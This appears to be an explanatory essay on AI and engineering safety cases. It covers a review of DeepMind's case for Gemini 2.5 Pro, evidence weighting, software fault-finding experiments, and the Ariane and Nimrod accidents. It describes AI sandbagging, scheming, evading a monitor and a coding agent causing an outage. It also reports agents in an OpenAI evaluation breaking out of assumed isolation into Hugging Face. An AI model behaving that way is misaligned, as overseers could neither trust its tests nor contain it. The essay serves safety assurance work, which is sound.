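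The reviewers also looked for exceptions that have not happened yet, by working out how the model could cause a disaster. In one scenario, an engineer lets a coding agent change the settings of a live service. The agent writes a plausible summary, the automated checks pass, and a colleague approves the change without noticing that it makes an outage more likely. The service later fails under normal load, and so do the payment companies, airlines and hospitals that depend on it. The only ability the agent needs is writing code. The reviewers judged this scenario moderately plausible unless the company had extra safeguards, but they did not estimate a probability.

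The reviewers then checked whether DeepMind's sources supported its premise that severe harm requires situational awareness. DeepMind had cited a 2022 report by Ajeya Cotra and a paper by Richard Ngo and colleagues. The reviewers agreed that Cotra's report supports the claim that deliberate scheming requires some situational awareness, but it does not establish how much. The paper by Ngo and colleagues also describes failures that require none, such as reward hacking.

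### Weighing the evidence

Evidence can be accurate and still support the wrong conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with American bombers in the Second World War. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to be a reason to add armour to the fuselage. The statistician Abraham Wald saw that the figures covered only planes that had returned. Planes could evidently survive many hits to the fuselage, and those with heavy engine damage were missing from the sample because they had crashed.

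Assurance 2.0 separates a claim about a measurement, such as "Gemini 2.5 Pro failed these tests", from the more useful claim that the developer wants to draw from it, such as "Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the stealth to cause severe harm". The second claim needs its own justification.

To judge how strongly a result supports the useful claim, a reviewer asks how likely the result would be if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio:

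likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if the claim is true) / P(evidence, if the claim is false)

Suppose the claim is that a model lacks stealth, and the evidence is that it failed to cover its tracks in a test. If a model without stealth would fail the test 90% of the time, and a model with stealth would fail 30% of the time, perhaps because it handled the software badly, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.3, or 3. A reviewer who began with even odds that the model lacked stealth should now put the odds at 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

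Now suppose that a model with stealth would usually hide it by sandbagging, and so would also fail the test 90% of the time. The ratio falls to 1, and the reviewer should stay at even odds. The same test result is now worthless as evidence, because it is equally likely whether or not the model has stealth.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend several measures of how strongly evidence supports a claim. One, which comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. It is zero for worthless evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. They also show mathematically that a second piece of evidence adds most when, given the first, it would be unlikely unless the claim were true. After a long run of successful tests, another success of the same kind is unsurprising, so a developer would learn more from a different kind of evidence, such as an analysis of the program's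 code.

By this standard, DeepMind's 11 tests of situational awareness provide much less evidence than 11 independent tests would. If each of the nine configuration-file tests had a likelihood ratio of 3 and they were fully independent, their combined ratio would be 3^9, or 19,683. If they were all in effect the same test, it would be 3. The reviewers thought the 11 tests amounted to about three distinct ones.

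The reviewers also gave most weight to two of the five stealth tests, covering tracks and evading the monitor, because these directly required the model to hide something. A model might fail the long rule-breaking task only because it planned badly, and the test of steering decisions measured persuasion at least as much as stealth. The review is not quite consistent about that last test and the one on patterns of oversight. In one passage the reviewers say these two tests barely distinguish a stealthy model from any other, and in another they treat them as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim.

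The reviewers gave their verdicts in words, on a five-point scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation:

| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reviewers' verdict |
|---|---|
| It does not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tests | Moderate confirmation |
| It lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment | Weak confirmation |
| It does not reliably show the situationally aware behaviour that DeepMind tested | Moderate confirmation |
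| It lacks the situational awareness that would matter in deployment | Weak confirmation |

DeepMind's argument needs one of the two deployment claims to be true, and the reviewers found only weak support for either.

They declined to publish likelihood ratios because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped too much to combine. Precise arithmetic would also not have settled the main disagreement, which was over whether the tests measured the right abilities and whether the results would carry over to real use. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found the exercise useful but did not find its results directly useful. In 2020, Bloomfield and Rushby had similarly recommended rough judgements such as "low" or "high" for most cases.

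### Building counter-cases

After looking for faults in the developer's argument, the reviewers write a counter-case, which is a separate argument for the opposite conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving this job to a separate team, which may think of objections that nobody working from the original argument would notice. A counter-case is easier to make than a safety case, since one strong unanswered objection can defeat a safety case. But a team working independently may raise objections that have little to do with the safety case.

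The reviewers wrote three counter-cases, all arguing that DeepMind had not shown that Gemini 2.5 Pro was incapable of causing severe harm. None claimed that the model would cause such harm.

The reviewers' first objection was to the tests. Besides their narrowness and the possibility of sandbagging, the reviewers argued that the tests record a model's behaviour without showing what it knows. A model that leaves a configuration file alone may not have realised that it could change the file, or may have realised and chosen not to. DeepMind did not examine the model's internal workings to find out which.

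The second concerned human oversight, and its most original point is that this oversight can be circular. If employees use a model to write the software that monitors AI systems, then DeepMind is relying partly on that model's work to oversee the model itself.

In the third, the reviewers argued that tests of a product are never enough without evidence about the organisation that makes it. They wanted to know, for example, who checks that the version in use is the version tested, and who has the authority to stop a release despite commercial pressure.

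The counter-cases vary in strength. The reviewers treated any single argument as able to defeat DeepMind's claim about its tests if it was strong enough, but a narrow set of tests may only weaken a claim. They also faulted DeepMind for not proving that the model wasn't sandbagging, but did not show that any developer could prove this. The circularity objection is harder to answer because it would remain even if every test result were correct.

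Some engineers build the whole safety case by eliminative argumentation, in which the developer starts from the claim that the system is unsafe, lists the reasons why it might be, and tries to refute each one. The idea goes back to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that scientists should establish a theory by ruling out the ways it could be wrong. Engineers have used this method for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. It makes the developer concentrate on how things could go wrong, which gives some protection against confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

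Eliminative argumentation has its own measure of confidence, which *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains. The developer reports how many defeaters, or doubts about the argument, were resolved and how many were found, so 18|20 means 18 resolved out of 20. Confidence grows as the developer finds and resolves more defeaters, but the method does not define by how much. Trivial and fatal defeaters also count equally. A team that found three defeaters and resolved them all could report 3|3, which looks better than 18|20 even if the team with 18|20 searched much harder.

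### Judging the remaining doubt

The last step is to decide which doubts to accept, since no developer can resolve them all. For each unresolved defeater, the developer estimates how likely it is that setting the doubt aside is a mistake, and how bad the consequences would be. A doubt that poses a significant risk needs more work, while minor doubts may stay if there are few enough of them. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a program that checks software for errors and produces warnings that a person has to judge because the program cannot decide them, where ten such judgements might be acceptable but a hundred would not.

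DeepMind listed its own doubts but stated that the case should hold for the near future. The reviewers took this to mean that DeepMind had accepted the risks, but they found no estimate of how large the risks were and no reason for accepting them. They therefore considered the case incomplete and did not try to say how much confidence it deserved.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that reviewers decide how confident to be in a safety case only after its logic has passed review. Many researchers have tried to calculate confidence directly from a safety case. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 such methods and, by altering the inventors' own examples, got implausible results from all of them. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that these methods were trying to measure confidence and check the logic at the same time.

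Their own two early methods were simple calculations, either multiplying together the confidence in each part of the argument or adding up the doubts. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applied both to a fragment of a cyber misuse case with seven parts. For 95% confidence in the fragment, each part needed 99.3%, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. A full case has many more parts, and few judgements about future cyberattacks deserve 99.3% confidence.

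These methods also, oddly, give a higher confidence figure when a whole branch of the argument is deleted along with its evidence, because there is one less doubt to count. Bloomfield and Rushby pointed out that a deletion normally breaks the logic, so someone has to repair and reassess the argument. But in August 2025 they stopped recommending either method for general use, in favour of newer ones that account for how the parts of an argument support each other.

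### How far to trust the review

The six reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its top claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. The published review contains no reply from DeepMind. The reviewers acknowledge that DeepMind may have addressed some of the gaps in work the public has not seen, such as an internal hazard analysis.

The reviewers were also unsure what the case was for. DeepMind cited it in the documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it may have been a research exercise that played no part in the decision to release the model. The reviewers judged it as a case supporting a deployment decision, and by that standard its gaps are serious, though many would be ordinary limitations in a research paper. They praised the paper for being unusually explicit about its argument and its weaknesses, and attributed its shortcomings more to the state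 of the field than to DeepMind.

The six who reported success with Assurance 2.0 included one of its authors, Bloomfield. No second team reviewed the same case, with or without the method, so it is hard to say how much the method contributed. The review itself gives some reason for caution, because the six had between them already noticed many of the problems in their first readings, before the structured work that developed them in detail. Some good questions from those first readings then got lost. One was whether the model was inclined to scheme, since DeepMind had asked only whether it could. Another was whether a model might be able to scheme partially, since the case treated scheming as something a model either can or cannot do.

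Readers can check several findings without trusting the reviewers. The case does not define "severe harm", nine of the tests involve a configuration file, and the CrowdStrike outage is publicly documented. The verdicts of "moderate" and "weak", however, depend on the judgement of a few reviewers who had set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy. They did this to counter the developer's confirmation bias, but it may have introduced another bias.

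One way to test the objections is to see whether they help anyone write a better case. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) imagined a company that makes robots that work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write some of their software. They started from DeepMind's case but replaced its premise about human oversight with an argument covering the separate routes by which the agent could cause harm, and added controls on the code it writes. This raised practical questions that DeepMind's version had not, such as how quickly the company could respond after detecting a problem, and what it would do about code already running in robots it had sold. Because the company is fictional and the lead author also led the review, the exercise shows only that the case can be repaired on paper.

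### Whether every step should be deductive

The reviewers' strictness reflects Bloomfield and Rushby's preference for deductive steps, in which the premises guarantee the conclusion. They argue that if the premises only strongly suggest the conclusion, either the step is a mistake or a premise is missing, and the gap could hide a safety flaw. Other specialists dispute this preference.

The hospital's argument that "the assistant answered 300 questions safely, so it rarely gives dangerous answers" is an inductive step. To make it deductive, as the rule requires, the hospital would add the assumptions behind the rule of three as premises, such as random sampling and accurate marking. It would also weaken the conclusion to "the test rules out a failure rate above 1% at the 95% level", which follows from the premises by arithmetic. The uncertainty remains, but part of it is now stated in the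 conclusion and the rest is in premises that someone can check.

DeepMind infers that a model lacks an ability from the fact that it failed the tests. This inference would need a premise such as "a model with dangerous stealth would have passed at least some of these tests". Few people would accept that premise without asking about sandbagging, or about what the model could do with better tools. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that the purpose of writing the premise down is to prompt such questions.

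*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, by contrast, argues that deduction suits traditional engineering, where one can often reason that a system is safe because all its components are, but suits AI less well because models behave probabilistically and people use them in unpredictable ways. It proposes keeping deduction for the parts of a case that depend on fixed rules or the system's design, and allowing statistical inference, analogy and abduction (inferring whatever best explains the observations) elsewhere. Feakins and colleagues, who come from traditional safety engineering, also regard qualitative reasoning about risk as legitimate, and they doubt that mathematical proof of a program's correctness can work for large neural networks.

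The two sides agree on more than the dispute suggests. Bloomfield and Rushby think premises about the real world can be plausible but not certain. Their name for this style of reasoning, "natural language deductivism", was coined as a criticism, to argue that people do not really reason this way. A careful reviewer who accepts arguments by analogy would still ask how closely an AI agent resembles an employee, and would raise much the same objections about its speed and the volume of its work.

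The choice of standard matters more for the deployment decision. Under the deductive standard, DeepMind's claim is unsupported until someone closes the gap between the tests and real use. A more permissive reviewer could give the failed tests some weight, and might consider them enough for a limited release with close monitoring. The deductive standard is safer when a mistake would be catastrophic. But the missing premise may be something like "there is no other way for this model to cause severe harm", which nobody can establish for a general-purpose model. A standard that no case can meet does not help a developer choose between a better case and a worse one. Bloomfield and Rushby make some allowance for this early in development, when they would accept an inductive step if the developer adds an unsupported premise reading "something missing here" to keep the gap visible.

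A more basic objection is that arguments of either kind take time that developers could spend finding things out. Feakins and colleagues report that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases make people reason worse, and would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout a system's development, and that the criticism applies to cases written at the end to justify a finished model.

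## Whether reasoning and testing catch different errors

Greenblatt's advice to concentrate on collecting evidence would be right if enough testing found everything that a careful reviewer finds. Researchers can test this by giving people something that contains known errors and seeing which ones each method finds. This is hard with a safety case, because nobody has a complete list of what is wrong with one. Software researchers have been doing it with small programs since the 1970s. They compare people who run a program with people who only read its code, which is the closest software equivalent of logical analysis.

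### Reading and testing the same programs

In *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections*, Myers (1978) had 59 experienced professionals look for errors in one small program, using seven methods. Those who went through the code together, in a walkthrough or inspection, found about as many errors as those who ran the program. Each method caught some kinds of error better than others, and individuals differed enormously in how well they did.

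Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, ran a more detailed experiment with 42 students and 32 professionals. The professionals wrote satellite support software for NASA and one of its contractors, and had ten years' experience on average. The four programs ranged from about 145 to 365 lines and contained 34 faults between them, most of which their original programmers had made. Each participant worked on three programs and used a different method on each:

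- In code reading, participants had the specification and the code but could not run the program. They worked out what each small piece did, combined the pieces to find out what the whole program did, and compared that with the specification.
- In functional testing, they had the specification and could run the program, but could not see the code. They chose typical inputs and inputs at the limits of what the program should accept.
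- In structural testing, they had the code and chose inputs until every statement had run at least once. Only then did they see the specification and judge whether the outputs were right.

The professionals found an average of 5.1 faults per program by reading, 4.5 by functional testing and 3.3 by structural testing. Reading was also faster, at 3.3 faults an hour against 1.8 for either kind of testing. The professionals mostly used functional testing at work and wrongly believed it was the most effective method. In one group of students, reading and functional testing did equally well and structural testing did worse, while the other group showed no reliable difference between the methods.

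Over all 74 participants, reading and functional testing found almost the same share of the faults, but they found different ones:

| Type of fault | Code reading | Functional testing | Structural testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface (wrong assumptions about another part of the program) | 47% | 31% | 25% |
| Control (the program takes the wrong path) | 43% | 67% | 49% |
| Omission (the programmer left something out) | 56% | 61% | 39% |
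| All faults | 54% | 55% | 41% |

The omission row counts some of the same faults as the two above it, because Basili and Selby classified every fault in two ways. They suggest that readers did well on interface faults because they had to work out how the pieces fitted together. Functional testers probably did well on control faults because a program that takes the wrong path often produces visibly wrong output. Structural testers did badly on omissions because they chose inputs to exercise the code that was there, not to check for code that was missing. In 44% of cases they found no omissions.

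Basili and Selby also recorded every input that the testers tried, so they could separate faults that the inputs never exposed from faults that the testers overlooked. On average, the inputs made 68% of the faults visible in the program's output, but the testers missed 30% of those, even with the specification to hand. The rule of three assumes that whoever checks the output notices every failure, so it does not account for such misses.

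After checking each program, the professionals estimated what share of its faults they had found. On average they guessed 75%, but the true figure was 50%. The readers' estimates tracked their actual results fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.79. The functional testers' estimates had no correlation with their results, so they would not have helped a manager decide when to stop testing.

Other experiments have had mixed results on which method finds more faults. In an earlier study by William Hetzel, which Basili and Selby cite, functional testing beat reading. Roper, Wood and Miller, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Defect Detection Techniques*, gave 47 students small programs in a different language and found the three methods about equally effective, though the best one depended on the program and its faults. Juristo, Vegas and colleagues (2012), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Equivalence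 Partitioning, Branch Testing and Code Reading*, also studied students and found that both kinds of testing did better than reading. Some of the variation may be due to the participants, since reading by this method is a skill and Basili and Selby's professionals had far more experience than most students.

Studies have more consistently found that different methods catch different faults. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, report this result for the experiments that compared methods fault by fault, including a 1991 experiment by Timothy Shimeall and Nancy Leveson.

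### Adding a second person or a second method

Littlewood and colleagues illustrate the point with an experiment on railway signalling. Psychologists taught students the principles of signalling, then trained half to check code and half to test it. The results cover 27 checkers and 36 testers, who each worked on two simulated programs. Each program contained eight faults copied from mistakes made at signalling companies, and either method could in principle reveal all eight.

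The average checker missed 43% of the faults and the average tester 48%, but the two groups differed much more on single faults. In the second program, 15% of checkers and 94% of testers missed one fault, while 81% of checkers and 28% of testers missed another.

Four of the 16 faults involved labels that describe which way trains may travel over a stretch of track. Engineers at the signalling companies made mistakes when writing these labels and overlooked such mistakes when checking each other's work. In the experiment, checkers missed these faults 70% of the time and testers 29%. For the other twelve faults, checkers missed 33% and testers 55%. A checker who misreads the labelling rule in the same way as the engineer will see nothing wrong, while a tester may notice that a route does not work.

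From the miss rates for each fault, Littlewood and colleagues calculated what pairs of people would miss if they worked separately and pooled their findings:

| Who looks for faults | Share of faults missed |
|---|---|
| One checker | 43% |
| One tester | 48% |
| Two checkers | 24% |
| Two testers | 31% |
| One checker and one tester | 19% |

Most of the gain comes from adding a second person. A second checker lowers the share of errors missed by 18 percentage points. Adding a tester instead lowers it by 24, and the extra six points come from the difference in method. These figures are for calculated pairs, but results from real ones point the same way. In Myers's experiment, the methods that found the most errors for the effort involved had two people test the program separately and then combine their results. Roper and colleagues found the three methods consistently much more effective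 in combination than alone.

The best mix of checkers and testers depends on which kinds of error are common. If half of the faults had involved track labels instead of a quarter, two testers would have done very slightly better than a checker and a tester. A developer with a new kind of system may not know which kinds of error to expect.

### From programs to safety arguments

The programs in these experiments were short, and a session typically lasted a few hours. Lott and Rombach (1996), in *Repeatable Software Engineering Experiments for Comparing Defect-Detection Techniques*, caution that results from tiny programs and inexperienced participants may not hold when professionals test large systems. The results also may not apply to safety cases, for more specific reasons.

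The participants could judge a program against its specification, and Basili and Selby deliberately left out faults in the specification. In a safety case, specification faults are often the serious ones. For example, the designers of the hospital's assistant may never have asked it to consider allergies. Every fault in Basili and Selby's programs would have shown up in the output for some input, but no question put to the hospital's assistant would reveal that the pharmacist had stopped reading drafts carefully. Reviewing and testing may therefore overlap less in a safety case than they did in the experiments.

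The success of code reading itself does not carry over to AI. A code reader can work out line by line what a program will do, whereas someone who reviews an AI safety case reads an argument about a model whose inner workings nobody can follow in this way. Review can find, for example, a gap between DeepMind's tests and the conclusions it draws from them, but not the equivalent of a wrong line of code in Gemini 2.5 Pro. To find errors in the model's behaviour, developers depend much more on tests than Basili and Selby's professionals did.

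Lott and Rombach point out that people can read a software design before there is anything to run, and that design errors are very expensive to repair if nobody notices them until testing begins. Before paying for a set of tests, an AI developer can likewise ask whether they would support its safety claim.

### Bugs in software that has been proved correct

A mathematical proof that a program meets its specification is the strictest form of reasoning about software, and so the form most likely to replace testing. Two teams tested software that had been verified this way to find out what the proofs had missed.

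Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, studied compilers, which translate programmers' code into processor instructions. A compiler error is dangerous because it can introduce a fault into a correct program. The researchers built Csmith, a tool that generates random but valid C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong, so nobody had to work out the correct output in advance.

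"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that uncovered more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler tested sometimes crashed and sometimes produced wrong code without warning, including CompCert, whose central part has a computer-checked proof that it preserves the meaning of the program.

The CompCert bugs were in parts that the proof did not cover. Some were in the front end, the part that first reads the program, which the developers had not yet verified. Others came from the mathematical description of the processor, on which the proof relied. The proof was correct for the processor as described, but the description omitted a limit on the size of a number inside one kind of instruction, so CompCert could produce an instruction containing a number too large to fit.

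After CompCert's developers had fixed these problems, Yang and colleagues used about six years of processor time trying to make the newest version produce wrong code, and failed. Every other compiler they tested did produce wrong code. CompCert's middle stages, which the proof covered, had none of the bugs they had found in the middle stages of all the others.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems in which several computers must stay in agreement even when some fail or messages are lost. All three had computer-checked proofs. By reviewing and testing the code, the researchers found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to users.

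Every bug was at a boundary between the verified part and something else. Some were in the specification, so the proof established the wrong property. Others were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the operating system, or in auxiliary tools, including ones used to check the proofs. Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no errors in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement, though they looked specifically for such errors.

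In both studies the proofs eliminated, as intended, a whole class of errors that testing alone could only have reduced. The remaining errors were in the premises and the unproved parts. Testing is well suited to finding these because a test runs the whole system, including parts that nobody thought to list as assumptions. For example, Csmith could expose the missing limit in the processor description without anyone suspecting that it was missing.

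Safety-case arguments are far less rigorous than these proofs and depend on many more assumptions about people and organisations. There is no reason to expect those assumptions to be more reliable than the ones behind CompCert.

### The loss of Ariane 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket swerved off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the official inquiry report, traces the loss to reasoning that had been correct for an earlier rocket.

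The rocket had two identical inertial reference systems, which measured its movement and reported its orientation to the main computer. Their software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. The software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a format that can hold nothing larger than 32,767. A larger number would cause an error, and the unit was designed to shut itself down after any error.

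The engineers had analysed every operation that could cause such an error and found seven variables at risk. Protecting a variable uses processing time, and they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80% of its capacity, so they protected only four. They left the other three unprotected, reasoning that the values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

The horizontal velocity variable stayed within its limit on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast. At 36.7 seconds the value exceeded the limit and the backup unit shut down. The active unit, which ran the same software, shut down 0.05 seconds later. It then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated the data as flight measurements and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

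The rocket did not need the calculation that failed. It aligned the units before launch, and on Ariane 4 it kept running briefly after lift-off so that the crew could quickly restart an interrupted countdown, a feature they had used once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch procedure that made the feature unnecessary. Lions presumes that the engineers kept it because they thought it unwise to change software that had worked well.

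The supplier had tested the units rigorously in other respects, but nobody had tested one under Ariane 5 flight conditions. Engineers could have done so on the ground by feeding the unit artificial acceleration signals matching the planned flight while a turntable reproduced the rocket's rotation. Lions concludes that this test would have exposed the fault.

The project's simulations of complete flights before launch were a second opportunity to catch the error. Engineers had originally planned to include the real units with simulated sensor signals, but in 1992 they decided to use software models instead. The inquiry board accepted that their reasons were technically valid, but still thought it risky to assume that the units were sound because they had passed their own tests or had worked on Ariane 4.

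There is good support for the claim that the missing test would have prevented this accident, though such claims are often hindsight. Investigators later ran the units' software on a computer with the actual flight's trajectory, and the software failed in the same way.

Reviewers had missed the fault too. Lions describes reviews as the programme's main protection against failures and lists their shortcomings as a contributing factor in this one. The reviewers had not fully analysed the limits of the software or realised that the tests were too narrow to reveal them. Their task was harder because the source code gave no justification for leaving the three variables unprotected. The project partners had agreed on that decision, but the reasoning was in a large volume of documents where outside reviewers were unlikely to see it.

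The partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the specification for the rocket's inertial reference units, which weakened both review and testing. A reviewer who compared the software with the specification would have found no conflict, and a tester who followed the specification had no reason to simulate the new trajectory. A safety argument and a test plan that start from the same incomplete document can miss the same error.

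The Lions report recommends realistic tests of the complete system before every mission. It also recommends that reviews include people from outside the project and examine the substance of the arguments, not just confirm that the required checks were done. It advises engineers to give the documents that justify a design as much attention as the code.

### A safety case that assumed its conclusion

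Ariane's engineers made a specific inference that was wrong. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), an official inquiry led by a lawyer, found a more basic mistake in the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft. The inquiry investigated the loss of Nimrod XV230 over Afghanistan in September 2006, which killed all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto an exposed hot pipe and caught fire.

The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team drew up the aircraft's safety case, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages from the Review that appear in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that was full of errors and missed the key dangers.

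Haddon-Cave found that the search for hazards in the Nimrod had become a box-ticking exercise, because there was a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" after 30 years of successful flying. A safety argument produced this way can be valid in form and still give no additional reason to believe that the aircraft is safe.

The belief had some basis, because thirty years of flying is good evidence against faults that would have caused frequent accidents. It is much weaker evidence about the risk from a rare combination of a fuel leak and a hot pipe, or about how the risk changes as an aircraft ages. The safety case was meant to look for dangers that the flying record could not rule out, but it relied on that record instead.

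Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. This is harder to verify than the finding about Ariane, because nobody can redo the safety case with more careful authors. But the danger was a physical arrangement of pipes that people could inspect, so a serious search would plausibly have found it. Having an independent adviser did not help, which suggests that a second organisation adds little if it shares the first one's assumption.

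### Confirmation bias and how to counter it

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that writing a safety case invites confirmation bias, even when the work is careful. People who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and they tend to interpret ambiguous evidence as support. If their task were to show that the system is unsafe, they would look for different evidence and might interpret the same results differently.

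Leveson adds that engineers already try to build safe systems and convince themselves that they have succeeded. In her view, safety specialists are useful because they have the opposite aim of finding ways the system could cause harm. A safety case gives them the same aim as the engineers, which may remove much of their value.

The Nimrod safety case fits this account well, but it cannot settle the matter, because the people who wrote it might have done equally poor work if asked for a list of hazards. Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but making them shorter and simpler and calling them "risk cases", to direct attention towards what could go wrong.

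Defenders of safety cases mostly accept that the bias is real and try to design the process to counter it. For this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby want a separate team to write counter-cases, and eliminative argumentation requires developers to look for doubts about their own claims. An explicit argument also gives critics specific claims to challenge. Ariane's reviewers would have had a better chance of finding the fault if the reason for leaving the variable unprotected had been written beside the code.

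The review of DeepMind's safety case gives some support to each side. DeepMind had already acknowledged half of the defeaters that the reviewers listed, so its researchers had not ignored every objection to their conclusion. The other half came from people whose task was to challenge the case, though they may have found these partly because they were new to the case or because of their experience.

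Replacing arguments with tests would not remove the bias either. The professionals in Basili and Selby's study overestimated how many faults they had found, and they preferred the method they were used to even though it was not the most effective. A tester also decides which questions to ask, when to stop and whether an odd result counts as a failure. Someone who hopes to release the system can make each of these choices in its favour without noticing.

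Leveson and the defenders therefore agree that somebody should try to show that the system is unsafe, but they disagree about whether that person should work on a safety case. The choice of document probably matters less than who does the work and what they stand to gain. A developer under pressure to release a product could follow the eliminative method and list only doubts that are easy to answer, and a developer using Leveson's approach could list only minor hazards.

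Even a determined critic can overlook an assumption that everyone shares, and exposing it may then require running the system. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation assuming that its AI agents were isolated, but the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and found that the agents had not been isolated from one another either.

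## How much confidence argument and tests give together

If reviewers and testers both examine a system and find no faults, the chance that a fault remains depends on how good each check is and on whether faults that get past one check also tend to get past the other.

### Faults that both checks miss

If a review detects a share p of faults, testing detects a share q, and the two miss faults independently, then the share that both miss is (1 − p)(1 − q). For example, a review that catches 60% of faults and tests that catch 50% together miss 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%.

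In practice some faults are harder to find than others. Suppose reviewers catch every fault in an easy half and miss 80% of those in a hard half, so that they still catch 60% overall. Suppose testers miss 25% of the same easy faults and 75% of the hard ones. Together they miss none of the easy faults but 60% of the hard ones (0.8 × 0.75), so 30% of all faults survive. If testers instead missed 75% of the easy faults and 25% of the hard ones, only 10% would survive.

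The general formula is:

chance that both miss = (1 − p)(1 − q) + covariance

The covariance measures how much the reviewers' and testers' miss rates vary together across faults. It is +0.10 when both tend to miss the same faults, and −0.10 when each tends to miss the faults the other catches.

In Littlewood and colleagues' model of fault finding, each possible fault has its own probability of getting past a reviewer and its own probability of getting past a tester. For any particular fault, the reviewer and tester succeed or fail independently. Their results are dependent overall because nobody knows in advance which faults are present. A fault that a reviewer has missed is probably hard for reviewers to find, but it may be hard or easy for testers.

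A second reviewer is bound to struggle with roughly the same faults as the first, so the covariance between two uses of one method can never be negative. In the railway signalling experiment, two checkers both missed 24% of the faults, but would have missed only 18% if their misses had been independent.

With one checker and one tester, the covariance was slightly positive for the first program, where the pair missed 19.9% of faults against 19.4% under independence, and clearly negative for the second, where the pair missed 17.9% against 21.7%. Since the sign differed between two small programs from one industry, a developer can't safely assume that a value measured on other software holds for a new AI system. Littlewood and colleagues proved one general result in favour of mixing methods. If using one method twice would miss the same share of faults as using the other twice, using each once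 will miss fewer, unless every fault is exactly as hard to find with one method as with the other.

### Adding clean tests to an argument

A hospital needs to know how likely its assistant is to have a fault, given that the argument looked good and the tests found no faults. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the answer. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

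Suppose the hospital is worried that the assistant sometimes confuses micrograms with milligrams. After studying the safety case, a reviewer is 90% confident that the assistant doesn't have this fault. If it does, the fault shows up in 1% of trials. The hospital runs 300 trials, and the fault appears in none of them.

A fault of this kind would stay hidden through all 300 trials with probability 0.99^300, or about 0.049. A clean record can come about in two ways, because the fault is absent or because it is present and did not show. Bayes' rule divides the probability of the first by the total for both:

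0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.049) ≈ 0.995

The reviewer's doubt falls from 10% to about 0.5%.

Now suppose that the fault, if present, has an even chance of never showing under test. It might affect only premature babies, for example, and the test questions might not include any. The probability of a clean record despite the fault is now 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.049, or about 0.525, and the confidence becomes:

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.525) ≈ 0.945

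More trials would add almost nothing. Even an unlimited number of clean trials would leave the 0.5 unchanged, so confidence would reach only 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5), or about 0.947.

Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *Acceptance Criteria for Critical Software Based on Testability Estimates and Test Results*, define testability as the probability that a program will fail a test if it contains a fault. The ceiling on confidence exists because the fault may have a testability of zero. The average testability is also lower in the second version of the example, at 0.5% compared with 1% in the first, but this does not cause the ceiling. If testability were known to be exactly 0.5%, 300 clean trials would raise confidence to 97.6%, and further clean trials would keep raising it.

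The hospital can raise the ceiling only with a better argument or a different kind of evidence. A pharmacist from the neonatal ward could write questions about premature babies. If that cut the chance of an untestable fault from 50% to 10%, the ceiling would rise to 98.9%. Or the developer could handle all units in a separate piece of code and analyse it to show that the mix-up cannot happen, which would raise the starting confidence. Either way, someone first has to work out what the existing tests cannot detect.

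An even chance of an untestable fault may be realistic, because a fault that has survived a review is not typical. If the people who wrote the safety case never thought of premature babies, the people who wrote the test questions may not have either. Such shared oversights are another example of positive covariance, which lowers the ceiling on confidence.

### Two legs for one claim

Engineers call each separate line of support for a safety claim an argument leg. One British defence standard suggested using both a mathematical proof and a statistical test as legs for critical software. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) examines how much confidence a second leg adds.

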